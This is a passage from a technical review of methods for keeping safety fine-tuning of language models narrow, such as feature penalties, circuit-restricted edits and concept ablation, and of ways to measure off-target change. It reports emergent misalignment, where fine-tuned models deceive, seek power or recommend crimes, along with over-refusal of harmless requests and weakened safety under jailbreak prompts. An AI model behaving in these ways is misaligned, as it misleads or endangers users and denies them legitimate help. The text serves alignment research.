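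The closest published method is an optional loss that Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) added to their safety training in *Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation*. They constructed a "safety subspace", a small set of directions associated with safe replies, and penalised the squared length of the part of each activation outside it. As they write it, the loss applies to the activation itself, not to its change. Suppose the reference activation has 3 units inside the subspace and 50 outside it, and training moves it to 5 and 60. The orthogonal form gives a penalty of 10² = 100, while their loss gives 60² = 3,600, of which 2,500 would apply even to an untouched model. Their loss therefore pushes the model to drop whatever is unrelated to safety rather than preserve it.

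In their test on Gemma 2 2B, the loss raised the share of safe replies from 87.6% to 90.4% when added to ordinary low-rank training, but lowered it from 96.8% to 95.2% when added to their main method, which already starts training from the safety subspace. The comparison covers only safety scores, so it doesn't show whether the loss preserved other behaviour.

### A one-sided penalty on SAE features

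Both forms above penalise movement in either direction equally. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, penalised a set of SAE features only for moving in the harmful direction. They wanted to prevent emergent misalignment while a model learned a narrow task, so their penalty protects existing good behaviour during other training.

For their main task, they trained Llama 3.1 8B on 5,900 examples of incorrect financial advice. The model was supposed to learn to give such advice, but not to deceive, seek power or recommend crimes in unrelated conversations. Ordinary training teaches these two kinds of bad behaviour together, so the penalty had to separate them.

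To choose the features, they first trained a model without the penalty and let it become misaligned. They took the 250 features that had risen most and the 250 that had fallen most, then steered each one in both models. A feature qualified if steering it in the direction of the shift made the original model misbehave and steering it the opposite way made the misaligned model behave better. They adjusted the steering strength so that no more than 10% of replies became incoherent, then kept the 20 most effective features.

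The features that had risen form the set $K^+$, and those that had fallen form $K^-$. With $z$ for a feature's activation, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{block}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,t}\left[\sum_{k\in K^+}\text{ReLU}\big(z^{\theta}_{t,k}-z^{\text{ref}}_{t,k}\big)^2 + \sum_{k\in K^-}\text{ReLU}\big(z^{\text{ref}}_{t,k}-z^{\theta}_{t,k}\big)^2\right]$$

and the total loss is the ordinary fine-tuning loss plus λ times this. The average runs over the tokens of the training replies, and the reference model reads the same text. Suppose a feature in $K^+$ has an activation of 1.0 in the reference model. If training raises it to 1.5, the charge is 0.25, but if training lowers it to 0.4, the charge is zero. For a feature in $K^-$, a fall from 2.0 to 1.2 costs 0.64, and a rise costs nothing.

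Ustaomeroglu and Qu measured misalignment on 29 prompts that they had not used to select features. The original model gave no misaligned replies to these prompts. The table shows the results after one training pass through the financial data.

| Layers trained | λ | Misaligned replies | Incoherent replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 0 | 40% | Low |
| All 32 | 1,000 | 21% | Almost unchanged |
| All 32 | 100,000 | 2.8% | 12% |
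| 1 to 20 | 0 | 38% | Low |
| 1 to 20 | 50,000 | 3% | Close to the level at λ = 0 |

The penalty acts at layer 20. When the layers above it were free to train, a heavy penalty made the model safer but also made some of its text incoherent. Freezing those layers prevented most of the incoherence, and the model still learned to give bad financial advice. The values of λ are very large because the squared feature changes are small, so λ isn't comparable with the weights in other penalties.

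The same 20 features also worked for other training tasks. In six domains, including legal advice and vulnerable code, a λ of 13,000 cut misalignment by an average of 93% relative to unpenalised training. Incoherent replies rose by 2.72 percentage points, and performance on the trained task fell by 4.14% in relative terms. Ustaomeroglu and Qu repeated the whole procedure on a 1-billion-parameter Llama and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with similar results. These results apply only to short training, because misalignment gradually came back when they trained for more epochs.

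Several control experiments suggest that the choice of features explains the result. Penalising 20 random features had no effect. Penalising the 20 features that had changed most, chosen without the steering tests, helped only partly. This supports OpenAI's finding that the features that change most are often not the ones that matter. Shuffling the features between $K^+$ and $K^-$ or using only one of the two sets also weakened the effect.

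Misalignment also dropped sharply when the set of penalised features grew from 10 to 13, but penalising only the three added features had little effect. The misbehaviour seems to depend on a group of features, so the model can still learn it through the others when only some are penalised. Larger sets, some with features from other training runs, worked better still. The best set had 42 features, but the paper gives inconsistent results for it at a λ of 10,000. It reports the reduction in misalignment as 97% in one place and 95.1% in another, and the gain on the trained task as either 40% or 25%.

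Ustaomeroglu and Qu also compared their method with a KL penalty against the original model. For a similar reduction in misalignment, the KL penalty usually reduced performance on the trained task more. This is plausible because a model has to change its predictions to give worse financial advice, and a KL penalty penalises such changes wherever it applies. But the effect of a KL penalty depends heavily on the data it is applied to, as the political persuasion experiment showed, so a KL penalty on a carefully chosen retain set might do as well as their method.

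### Using feature penalties in safety training

A trainer could use the same loss to keep safety training narrow, but has to choose the features carefully. In the chemistry example, the fault arises because later layers learn to refuse whenever the feature for chemical vocabulary is active. That feature's own activation may be exactly the same before and after training, so penalising changes in it may not prevent the fault. The trainer has to penalise changes in a later feature, such as a general refusal feature, or freeze the layers that could form the unwanted link.

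One-sided penalties work well here. For harmless chemistry questions, the trainer puts the refusal feature in $K^+$, which penalises any increase. For requests for phishing emails, which the model should keep refusing, the trainer puts the same feature in $K^-$, which penalises only a decrease. For weapons questions, the feature goes in neither set, so the penalty doesn't restrict it. This requires labels for the three groups of inputs, which BLOCK-EM did not need.

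The gradient can also disappear when a feature falls too far. Many SAEs end their encoder with a ReLU, so a feature that should be at 2.0 may drop to zero. The penalty is then 4, but a small change in the activation leaves the feature at zero, so there is no gradient to bring it back. This affects features in $K^-$ but not $K^+$, because a feature that has risen above its reference value is necessarily active. Penalising the value before the ReLU avoids the problem.

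SASFT, a method for multilingual models, uses those earlier values to address unexpected switches of language, such as a Chinese word in the middle of an English answer. During ordinary fine-tuning, it holds down SAE features specific to languages that do not belong in the reply. This suits features that have a clear correct level. A feature for Chinese should be low throughout an English answer, whatever the reference model does. Few safety features have such a clear level, because a feature for violence should be active in a history lesson and a feature for refusal should be active after some requests.

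Feature-level Preference Optimization (FPO) constrains far more of the model. Like DPO, it trains on pairs of answers, and it keeps the model's SAE features close to those of the reference model. It can store the reference features in advance, which saves memory because few features are active at a time. When the preferred answers are refusals of harmful requests, this is safety training with a penalty on general drift. But FPO does not separate the features that should change from those that should stay, so, like a KL penalty, it protects whatever the reference model does on the examples used. Changes in features are easier to interpret than changes in predictions, but the trainer still cannot tell from them whether a change was intended.

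### Limits that training cannot buy its way past

A penalty puts a price on off-target change, and training pays that price when the gain is large enough. Suppose each unit of movement in an unwanted direction lowers the safety loss by $g$, and the penalty is $\lambda d^2$. Training then settles where the two balance:

$$\min_d\,(-g d + \lambda d^2) \quad\Rightarrow\quad d^{*} = \frac{g}{2\lambda}$$

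With $g = 0.4$, the unwanted movement is 2 when λ is 0.1, 0.2 when λ is 1, and 0.02 when λ is 10. It never reaches zero, however large λ gets, whereas a hard limit prevents the movement entirely.

For weights, a penalty and a hard limit are two ends of one scale:

$$P_{\text{weights}}(\theta) = \sum_i c_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{ref},i})^2$$

If $c_i$ is the same for every weight, this is a plain penalty on distance from the reference model. Setting $c_i$ to zero for some weights and infinity for the rest gives a mask, which confines all learning to the weights where $c_i$ is zero. Choosing those weights is difficult because changing even a small number of them can have broad effects.

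#### Starting in a safety subspace

SAILS, the main method of Wang, Ma and colleagues, is a form of safety training that doesn't require a penalty. It tries to steer learning through the choice of starting point. A low-rank adapter changes a weight matrix by adding the product $\Delta W = BA$, and the columns of $B$ are the directions the adapter can write to. SAILS initialises $B$ with directions from an SAE. To find them, the researchers compare feature activations on safe and unsafe replies, take the features that differ most, and reduce their directions to a small orthogonal set.

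SAILS gives the model a favourable start but does not confine the adapter to the safety subspace, because training continues to adjust $B$. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the subspace shifts. If $B$ stayed fixed after that start, the adapter could never write outside the safety subspace.

After SAILS training, 99.6% of Gemma 2 9B's replies to a held-out set of red-team prompts were safe, compared with 92.2% after full fine-tuning. The version of the model that Google had trained with human feedback scored 98.2%. The small share of parameters that SAILS trained, 0.19%, cannot explain the gain, because an ordinary adapter of the same size reached 92.4%. The average score on four general benchmarks was also higher after SAILS (0.404) than with the ordinary adapter (0.350) or full fine-tuning (0.313).

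These figures are better evidence of safety than of narrowness. The main comparison doesn't measure over-refusal, so a model that also refused the chemistry teacher would score just as well. The features themselves are also somewhat concerning, because their automatic labels include "data privacy and user consent" and "legal considerations and regulations", subjects a model should be able to discuss. SAILS picks features by how much they differ between safe and unsafe replies, a kind of ranking that worked only partly in BLOCK-EM. The researchers later confirmed that strengthening their features made replies to harmful prompts less toxic and that weakening them made replies more toxic. This confirms that the features influence safety but doesn't show that they influence little else.

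The mathematical case for using an SAE is also limited. Wang and colleagues prove that subtracting average activations cannot recover a safety subspace with $r > 1$ dimensions, and that the error is always $\sqrt{r-1}$, because one subtraction yields only one direction. The theorem does not cover subtracting averages for several different contrasts, which would yield several directions.

#### Editing only a located circuit

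In *C-ΔΘ Circuit Restricted Weight Arithmetic for Selective Refusal*, Kasliwal, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) look for the circuit behind refusal (the components on which the behaviour depends) and leave all weights outside it unchanged.

They begin with pairs of harmful and harmless prompts on the same topic. For each MLP output channel, they estimate its influence on refusal by averaging gradients along a path from the model's internal state on the harmless prompt to its state on the harmful one. They keep the highest-scoring fraction of channels in each layer, usually less than 5% of the model's weights. Then they train two copies of the model on the same harmful prompts, one to refuse and one to comply. A mask sets the gradient to zero for every weight outside the circuit. The final model is

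$$\theta' = \theta_{\text{ref}} + \alpha\,(\theta^{+} - \theta^{-})$$

where $\theta^+$ is the refusing copy, $\theta^-$ is the complying copy and α sets the strength. Whatever both copies learned from the prompts, such as their format, cancels in the subtraction.

The team tested this on six models and five categories of harm. In one especially useful comparison, they applied the same weight subtraction without a circuit mask. In another, they applied the mask to the lowest-scoring channels, which should have the least to do with refusal. Each table cell gives the percentages of harmful and harmless prompts refused, in that order.

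| Model and category | Before editing | No mask | Circuit only | Lowest-scoring channels only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, crime | 25.4 / 0.6 | 80.8 / 37.4 | 80.4 / 1.8 | 91.2 / 23.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, health | 11.0 / 0.6 | 64.0 / 28.8 | 34.4 / 3.4 | 21.0 / 1.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B, crime | 34.8 / 0.4 | 88.8 / 7.8 | 88.2 / 1.2 | 91.0 / 12.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B, legal advice | 1.0 / 0.4 | 23.4 / 3.8 | 24.4 / 2.8 | 82.0 / 37.6 |

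For crime, the circuit mask removed nearly all the over-refusal and kept the safety gain. Refusals of harmless requests exceeded 10% in only one of the 30 settings with the mask, and in about half without it. The masked edit was also weaker in some cases, such as health in the Llama model, so part of its selectivity came from changing less.

Kasliwal and colleagues' crime figure of 91.2% shows that a small set of supposedly irrelevant weights was enough to make the model refuse harmful and harmless prompts alike. This contradicts their reading of the last column, which they take as confirmation that they found the right circuit and from which they conclude that the remaining channels in the Llama model cannot produce refusal. Confining training to few weights therefore does not make its effect narrow, and confining it to the wrong weights can be worse than not limiting it at all.

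The circuit edits also had side effects. Editing Gemma 3 4B to refuse help with crime raised its refusal rate on SORRY-Bench's legal questions from 20% to 80%. The paper presents this as useful generalisation, but a trainer who meant to change only how the model handles crime would have to count it as off-target. On Llama 3.2 3B, the crime edit lowered the score on a general knowledge test from 61.7 to 55.7. The harmless test prompts were general rather than matched to each category, and each result comes from a single random seed. The method probably reduces indiscriminate refusal, but the tests don't show how it affects harmless prompts that resemble a targeted category.

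#### Removing a concept while the model trains

Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning (CAFT) blocks a mechanism instead of protecting the weights. The trainer identifies directions for an unwanted concept and removes them from the activations at chosen layers throughout training:

$$h \leftarrow (I - UU^\top)\,h$$

The columns of $U$ now span the concept to remove. Later layers never receive that part of the activation, so training cannot lower the loss by making them respond to it, and no gradient flows back through it to the earlier layers. After training, the trainer removes the projection, and the model can use the concept again. CAFT aims to prevent unintended generalisation from narrow training data, including emergent misalignment, so, like BLOCK-EM, it mainly protects general good behaviour during other training.

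In the chemistry example, if the trainer removes the direction for chemical vocabulary during safety training, the model must base refusal on something else, perhaps a user's intent to hurt people. The ammonia question then doesn't have the feature that triggers refusal. Once the projection is turned off, the model can still teach chemistry because its weights still contain the concept.

But the projection can also remove information that the intended change needs. Some requests for production steps are recognisable only by the chemicals they name, and a model that cannot represent those chemicals cannot learn to refuse those requests. The trainer may also miss some of the directions that carry chemical vocabulary, and training can still use those. Finally, the finished model runs without the projection, so its new weights receive activations they were not trained on, and the trainer has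 to test it with the projection switched off.

### Choosing between a limit and a penalty

A hard limit is the better choice when the intended change doesn't need the part of the model that the limit restricts. In BLOCK-EM, for example, the model could learn its task in the first 20 layers, and freezing the rest stopped them from interfering. A limit also suits a developer who has to guarantee that certain weights are identical to those of an approved model, which anyone can verify by comparing the two files. A hard limit needs no retain set during training, and training cannot break it to reach a lower safety loss.

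A penalty is safer than a hard limit when the trainer is unsure where the intended change belongs, or when that change shares directions with behaviour that should stay. Recognising a weapons request requires some knowledge of chemistry, and a penalty allows small changes to the directions that represent it if the safety gain is large enough. If a hard limit is in the wrong place, the model either fails to learn or, as in the edits to the lowest-scoring channels, learns an even broader rule in the space that remains. For the chemistry example, a sensible combination would be to freeze the layers after the penalised one, exempt the intended direction on weapons questions, and penalise every change on their harmless counterparts.

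## Measuring whether the change stayed narrow

A low penalty at the end of training is weak evidence of a narrow change, because training directly optimizes for a low penalty. A trainer needs measurements that played no part in training, preferably of a different kind, taken on new inputs. The trainer also can't test with anything used to choose settings, such as a set of harmless chemistry questions used to pick λ.

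| What the penalty compared | Independent checks |
|---|---|
| Predictions on the retain set | Whole replies to new near misses; activations in middle layers |
| Activations at chosen layers | Activations at other layers; whole replies |
| Chosen directions or features | The rest of the activation; features from a separately trained SAE |
| Weights | Replies and activations on every group of inputs |

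Each check compares the model trained with the penalty to the reference model to measure how much changed. A second comparison, with a model trained in the same way but without the penalty, shows whether the penalty affected the amount of change.

### Abilities, related behaviour and robustness

Behaviour is the first thing to measure, because it affects users directly and is the easiest part to test. *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, by Goyal and Daumé, proposes a framework for evaluating the steering of finished models. It separates efficacy, or whether the target behaviour changed, from three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that fluency and unrelated abilities are preserved. Control specificity means that closely related behaviour stays the same, and robust specificity means that it does so even when the inputs are unusual or adversarial. For each one, they report the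 change in a score, $\Delta = m(M') - m(M)$, where $M$ is the original model and $M'$ the altered one.

They tested the framework on steering meant to reduce over-refusal. Safety training usually does the reverse, so the experiment involves neither use of a penalty. The steered model was still supposed to refuse harmful requests. To test robustness, they combined 25 jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful requests, for 2,500 test inputs. The table shows percentages before and after steering with a method designed to leave genuine refusals alone. The two safety scores come from a classifier that judges whether replies are harmful.

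| | Harmless but suspicious-looking requests answered | General knowledge (MMLU) | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84 → 93 | 55 → 54 | 97 → 94 | 55 → 30 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 84 → 91 | 62 → 60 | 88 → 93 | 60 → 48 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 68 → 96 | 49 → 51 | 95 → 96 | 92 → 83 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 63 → 72 | 29 → 29 | 92 → 96 | 60 → 50 |

Safety under jailbreaks fell by 5 to 30 percentage points in every model with each of the five steering methods. An evaluation that used only the first three columns of figures would have missed this and approved all four models. Goyal and Daumé explain that a jailbreak moves a harmful request's activations close to those of harmless requests, so steering a model towards answering harmless requests also steers it towards answering the disguised harmful one.

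How they chose the steering strength suggests a further reason. They picked the value that gave the largest gap between compliance with harmless requests and compliance with harmful ones on a validation set. This selection took account of refusal of plain harmful requests but not refusal under jailbreaks, and only refusal under jailbreaks got much worse. A penalised training run has the same weakness if the trainer evaluates it on the kind of prompts used in training.

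For the model trained to refuse chemical weapons questions, the general tests would cover mathematics, code and fluency. Tests of related behaviour would cover whether it answers harmless chemistry questions and refuses other harmful requests. Robustness tests would present both kinds of request in forms not used in training, such as putting the ammonia question inside a short story, in another language, or at the end of a long conversation. Harmless requests written like jailbreaks are especially useful, because a model may have learned to refuse anything in that style. Few researchers run such tests. Goyal and Daumé reviewed twelve earlier steering methods and benchmarks, and found that two included tests of related behaviour and none tested its robustness.

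It also helps to report the intended and unintended changes on the same scale. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, did this for text formatting. Preference training had made Llama 3.1 8B use more bold text, emoji, tables, horizontal rules and em dashes. The researchers tried to prevent one of these habits at a time and measured how far each of the five returned to its earlier rate:

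$$\text{recovery} = \frac{r_{\text{trained}} - r_{\text{new}}}{r_{\text{trained}} - r_{\text{before}}}$$

Suppose preference training raises the share of replies with em dashes from 10% to 50%, and a run meant to prevent only bold text brings it down to 20%. Recovery for em dashes is then 75%. Most of the methods had strong effects like this on habits they did not target. Methods based on SAE features had weaker side effects, but they also reduced the targeted habit less. Formatting has little to do with safety, but it makes a good test case because a text search can count every instance without an AI judge.

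### Activations that hardly move and features that do

Measuring a model's internals can reveal changes that test prompts missed, but the result depends heavily on the measure. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B separately on four tasks, one of which was refusing harmful requests. The refusal task was ordinary safety training without a faithfulness penalty. He compared activations before and after training by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. Then he passed both sets through an SAE trained on the original model and compared the features. These are the results after 2,000 training examples.

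| | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training, activations | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.980 |
| Safety training, SAE features | 0.898 | 0.883 | 0.707 |
| Mathematics, activations | 0.996 | 0.993 | 0.968 |
| Mathematics, SAE features | 0.894 | 0.909 | 0.708 |
| Logical inference, activations | 0.996 | 0.992 | 0.960 |
| Logical inference, SAE features | 0.874 | 0.830 | 0.557 |

Chopra concludes that the apparent stability of the activations hides a substantial change in meaning. Part of this contrast comes from the measures themselves. Even a cosine of 0.980 allows an activation to move sideways by about a fifth of its length. Cosine similarity also stays high when activations share a large constant part. For example, the activations (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 0.99, although they differ in every entry except the first.

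SAE features can instead overstate a change. The SAEs in this experiment set a feature to zero until its input passes a threshold. If the threshold is 0.50, a rise from 0.49 to 0.51 switches the feature from 0 to 0.51, so a tiny change in the activation looks like a new concept. An SAE trained on the original model may also describe the new model's activations poorly. A trainer can estimate how much of the divergence comes from these causes by adding random changes to the original activations, equal in length to the real changes, and measuring the features again. The experiments did not include this control.

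Chopra took the measurements on held-out examples of each training task. For safety training these were harmful requests, where the internals are supposed to change, so the similarity of 0.707 shows how much they changed but not whether any of the change was off-target. To measure narrowness, the trainer would need to run the same comparison on near misses and unrelated requests. A faithful change would alter the features mainly on the target inputs and leave them close to the reference model's on the others.

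Counts of changed features need careful interpretation. Chopra reports that safety training, unlike the other tasks, disrupts early layers more than late ones, with 30 features at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But his procedure lists ten features for each unusual direction of change, and it found three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22, so the three-to-one ratio reflects the number of directions. By the similarity measure, safety training changed layer 22 far more than layer 7, as the other tasks did. The share of disrupted features that looked unrelated to the task is just as unreliable. At layer 22 after safety training, it was 40% with an SAE of about 16,000 features, 20% with 65,000 and 10% with 262,000. Since each list had ten features, these percentages correspond to four, two and one features.

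### Predicting side effects from sparse features

An SAE trained only on the reference model has no features for anything that training introduced. A crosscoder avoids this by learning one set of features for both models. It reads the two activations for the same token together and rebuilds each with its own decoder:

$$z = \text{TopK}\big(E[h^{\text{ref}};\,h^{\theta}]\big), \qquad \hat h^{\text{ref}} = zD^{\text{ref}}, \qquad \hat h^{\theta} = zD^{\theta}$$

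Here $E$ is the shared encoder, TopK keeps only the strongest features, and the two matrices $D$ hold each feature's direction in the two models. Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025) built on this idea in *Reviving Your MNEME*. Their method, MNEME, is meant to predict the side effects of fine-tuning from such features. They train the crosscoder on about 200 million tokens of general text or conversation, so the method doesn't require the fine-tuning data. They then estimate how strongly each feature contributes to each model's activations. A feature with a strength of 1.0 before fine-tuning and 0.3 afterwards has been suppressed. A language model describes the feature from the texts that activate it most and gives the description a short label, such as "chemistry" or "religion".

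Kassem and colleagues ran one of their tests on models trained to unlearn knowledge about biological, chemical and cyber weapons, which counts as safety training. They checked whether the labels matched the subjects in which each model's scores on a general knowledge test had fallen. The match was 92% to 98% in three models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, compared with 47% for random guesses. In a model that had become generally misaligned after training on insecure code, the labels matched the affected subjects of a harder knowledge test with 92.2% accuracy. For features tied to harmful behaviour in that model, accuracy was 68.2%, although the paper's introduction gives 50%.

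The last figure does not show how often the method raises false alarms. Precision was 100%, meaning that nothing was wrongly flagged, and accuracy equalled recall, the share of affected items that the method found, at 68.2%. This is possible only if the test contained no unaffected items, so flagging everything would have scored 100%. The figures for a model trained to obey every instruction follow the same pattern. In another test, where training on harmless instruction data had weakened a model's safety, MNEME scored 92.9%, slightly below the 94.1% of GPT-4o, which guessed from a description of the training without looking inside the model.

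MNEME is more useful for deciding what to test than for approving a model. If features about laboratory work or household chemicals have weakened in the weapons-trained model, the trainer can write new questions on those subjects. Kassem and colleagues acknowledge that the method finds correlations and can't show that a changed feature caused a side effect. Retraining on texts that strongly activated the changed features partly reversed the damage, which is some evidence that those features are related to it.

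### Traces on unrelated text

A narrow training set can change a model even on text that has nothing to do with it. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran fine-tuned models and their originals on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations at the middle layer:

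$$\bar\delta_j = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{web text}}\big[h^{\theta}_j(x) - h^{\text{ref}}_j(x)\big]$$

If training had affected only relevant inputs, this average should contain little information. The researchers converted it into the tokens it most resembled, which included "culinary" for a model trained on false claims about baking. They also added a multiple of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered unrelated questions. With this change, a model trained on risky financial advice responded to a request for a joke with investment tips.

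An AI agent that had these traces and could ask the models up to five questions identified the general purpose of training for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent without the traces did so for 39%, even with 50 questions. The models came from four families of experiments, including false facts and bad advice. None had been safety-trained, and their training did not include a penalty.

The same test takes little compute to run on the weapons-trained model. If the average difference on news reports and recipes resembles "solvent" or "I cannot", training has shifted the model's state on every input, including those unrelated to weapons. But if the faithfulness penalty already compared middle-layer activations on general text, it pushed this difference towards zero, so the trainer should look at other layers and another kind of text.

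Failing to find a trace is weaker evidence than finding one. Minder and colleagues found little or no trace after broad chat training, which changes a model a great deal. They suspect that the traces are a form of overfitting, because encoding a subject all the time lowers the loss when every training example concerns it. Their results support this, since mixing unrelated web text into the fine-tuning data weakened the traces considerably, even at a ratio of one to ten. At equal parts, the agent no longer reliably identified the purpose of training. Mixing also made the models learn the intended facts less well, most noticeably in a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. The CAFT method, which removes a concept's direction during training, reduced the traces only to a limited extent.

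### Steering with the refusal vector from before training

Comparing activations shows where they moved, and steering shows whether the rest of the model still responds to them as before. Bhalla and colleagues used steering to examine several ways of protecting a model's refusals during general preference training, which is also the purpose of a penalty that preserves existing safety. The preference data had taught models with 7 to 70 billion parameters to comply more often with harmful requests. The protective methods included removing data, altering the reward and steering during training.

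The researchers computed a refusal vector from each model as it was before preference training. They then added this same vector, at a range of strengths, to every model that came out of training and recorded how often it refused. The resulting curve normally has an S shape, which can be written as

$$P(\text{refuse}) = \sigma(b + k\alpha)$$

where σ is the function that turns log-odds into a probability, α is the steering strength, $b$ is the model's tendency to refuse without steering, and $k$ is its sensitivity to the vector. Training can change $b$ and $k$ separately. Suppose a model refuses a certain request 2% of the time, so that $b = -3.89$, and has $k = 2$. Steering at a strength of 2 raises refusal to 53%. If training leaves $b$ alone but halves $k$, the model still refuses 2% of the time without steering, and a purely behavioural test shows no change. With the same steering, it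 now refuses only 13% of the time.

Bhalla and colleagues found that models became less sensitive to steering when they were trained while being steered towards refusal on the preferred answers. The old vector had less effect on these models than on the others. A vector recomputed from the trained model also had less effect, but the loss was smaller. So the direction had moved, which a new vector can account for, and its link to refusal had also weakened. They suggest that the model had learned to counteract the steering because the preference data were pulling the other way. Steering on the rejected answers instead, or changing the reward, preserved the curve better. The paper plots these results as curves and gives no summary score.

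A trainer can apply the test to safety training by plotting a separate curve for each group of inputs. The curve should shift towards refusal on weapons questions and stay where it was on harmless chemistry questions. If the chemistry curve also shifts towards refusal, the model needs a smaller push before it refuses the teacher, even if it still answers every question in the ordinary test. The chemistry curve would have revealed the change in the earlier example, where training moved a chemistry question closer to the refusal threshold without crossing it. The test only covers refusal along one vector, so an unchanged curve doesn't show whether training affected mathematics or writing style.

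### Comparing methods under equal conditions

If a training run with a penalty on SAE features leaves fewer traces than one with a KL penalty, it may only be because the first run taught the model less. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) developed a protocol for this problem, Matched Coherence-Gated Evaluation, in *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* They compared sparse interventions, which alter selected SAE features, with dense interventions along a single direction. Both act while a finished model runs and leave its weights unchanged. Most of the experiments tested how localised each intervention's effect was by measuring how far it weakened refusal.

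The protocol compares the two at equal behavioural effect, to see which one reduces other abilities more, and at equal size of internal change, to see which one changes behaviour more. An output counts towards the behavioural effect only if it is coherent and a safety classifier labels it harmful. A second classifier, trained to detect whether a reply carries out the harmful request, checks the result.

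In Gemma 2 9B, sparse and dense interventions had about the same side effects on safety when matched by behavioural effect. When Luo and colleagues first compared interventions matched by size, they applied the sparse one to a single layer and the dense one to all layers. If a total change of 0.30 is spread over 30 layers, each layer gets only 0.01. The sparse intervention had a clear advantage in this comparison, which researchers usually read as a sign of precise control, but the difference in layers could also explain it. They therefore repeated the comparison with dense interventions at the same single layer, and then also confined these to the subspace spanned by the chosen SAE features. The table gives the sparse method's behavioural effect minus the dense method's, in percentage points.

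| Dense intervention | Change of about 0.15 | About 0.20 | About 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All layers | +9.4 | +10.4 | +6.6 |
| Same layer | −3.4 | −5.8 | −28.6 |
| Same layer and subspace | −0.6 | −3.7 | −20.4 |

The advantage reversed when both interventions used the same layers. All the differences are statistically significant except the −0.6 difference, and the second classifier gave the same ordering. Luo and colleagues still describe sparse features as the more surgical tool for removing a behaviour, which does not fit these figures. They also found large advantages for sparse features in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 27B, but only against dense interventions on all layers, so those results may have the same flaw.

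Other parts of the protocol caught errors that a single score would have hidden. At the strongest sparse setting, only 31% of outputs were coherent, and a human reader who checked 30 outputs marked both unsafe and incoherent found them all meaningless. In Gemma 2 2B, the first classifier labeled 47.7% of outputs harmful and coherent at one setting, while the second labeled only 0.8% that way. In safety training, the risk is the opposite, since a classifier may label a garbled reply or a repetitive loop as a refusal. This happened with the 3-billion-parameter model trained with the safety-direction penalty.

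Another control, altering a large random set of features in the 9B model, showed that tests of general knowledge and over-refusal can miss serious damage. The model's general knowledge score (69.2% to 68.1%) and its rate of refusing harmless requests (0.7% to 1.4%) barely changed, but its score on school mathematics fell from 70.0% to 38.3%.

One experiment strengthened refusal, as safety training does. To reduce compliance with harmful requests from 91% to 30%, the dense intervention needed a relative change in the model's internals of about 0.30, and the sparse one needed about 0.24. But the mathematics score fell by 3 percentage points with the dense intervention and by 19 with the sparse one. The smaller change did more harm, so the size of a change is a poor substitute for measuring its side effects.

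#### What carries over to training

The numbers from inference-time interventions do not carry over to training. The experimenter controls the size and location of an inference-time change, whereas training changes many weights by amounts that depend on the run. It therefore remains open whether SAE features are a better basis for a penalty than whole activations, though the logic of the comparison still applies with some adjustments.

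Matching the behavioural effect means comparing runs that refuse the same share of held-out weapons questions. Suppose the run without a penalty refuses 97% of them and 20% of harmless chemistry questions, while the run with a penalty refuses 90% and 8%. If an earlier checkpoint of the unpenalised run refused 90% and 9%, the penalty did little more than slow training, even though it looks successful when only the first two results are compared.

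Two runs can also be matched by how far their activations moved on average over the same inputs. The trainer then looks at where the activations moved and what that affected. To match layers and subspaces, the trainer gives both runs the same trainable layers and adapters of the same size. If the run with the feature penalty trained only the first 20 layers and the KL run trained all 32, a difference between them may come from the frozen layers. When a method confines training to a subspace, a fair comparison includes an ordinary run confined to the same subspace.

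Luo and colleagues estimate uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the test prompts and comparing both interventions on each resampled set. This also works for trained models, but it only measures uncertainty from the choice of prompts. Training runs with identical settings can also produce different results, so the trainer has to repeat each run with several random seeds.

### Faithfulness scores that rank the wrong circuit first

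Some trainers will want to check directly whether refusal now depends on the intended components. The usual method is to keep a circuit, switch off everything else, and measure how much of the behaviour remains. A faithfulness score of 100% means the circuit reproduces the full model's output. But errors can cancel out, which can give a worse circuit a better score.

Suppose three components produce the log-odds of refusing a weapons question. A detector for intent contributes +3, a detector for dangerous quantities +3, and a component that favours helpful answers −2, for a total of 4. A circuit with only the intent detector gives 3, or 75% of the total. A circuit with both detectors gives 6, or 150%. A score based on closeness to 100% ranks the second circuit lower, even though it contains more of the real mechanism. If higher percentages simply score better, the circuit with both detectors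 wrongly ranks above the complete one.

Errors can also cancel when averaged over prompts. If a circuit overestimates refusal by 2 on half the prompts and underestimates it by 2 on the other half, its average error is zero even though it is wrong on every prompt. Reporting the error on each prompt avoids this. The trainer should also remove components one at a time and test those with low scores, because Kasliwal and colleagues produced refusals by training only the lowest-scoring channels.

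### Harmless and pernicious divergence

A difference in activations is harmless if nothing later in the model depends on it, but squared distance still counts it in full. A harmful difference pushes activations outside their usual range and switches on normally inactive pathways.

Suppose an activation entry $s$ lies between 0 and 1 on ordinary text, and a later unit that contributes to refusal computes $\text{ReLU}(s-3)$, so it never fires in normal use. If a researcher steers $s$ up to 4, the unit fires and the model refuses, which makes $s$ look like part of the refusal mechanism even though no real prompt makes the unit fire. Training can also raise $s$ to 2.5 on chemistry homework. The unit still does not fire, and all outputs match the reference model's, but a role-playing prompt that adds another 1 to $s$ then produces a refusal that would not have occurred before training.

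To tell the two kinds apart, a trainer can undo one part of the change and see whether anything happens. Minder and colleagues did this with the traces they had found. They ran both models on the same text and replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's value:

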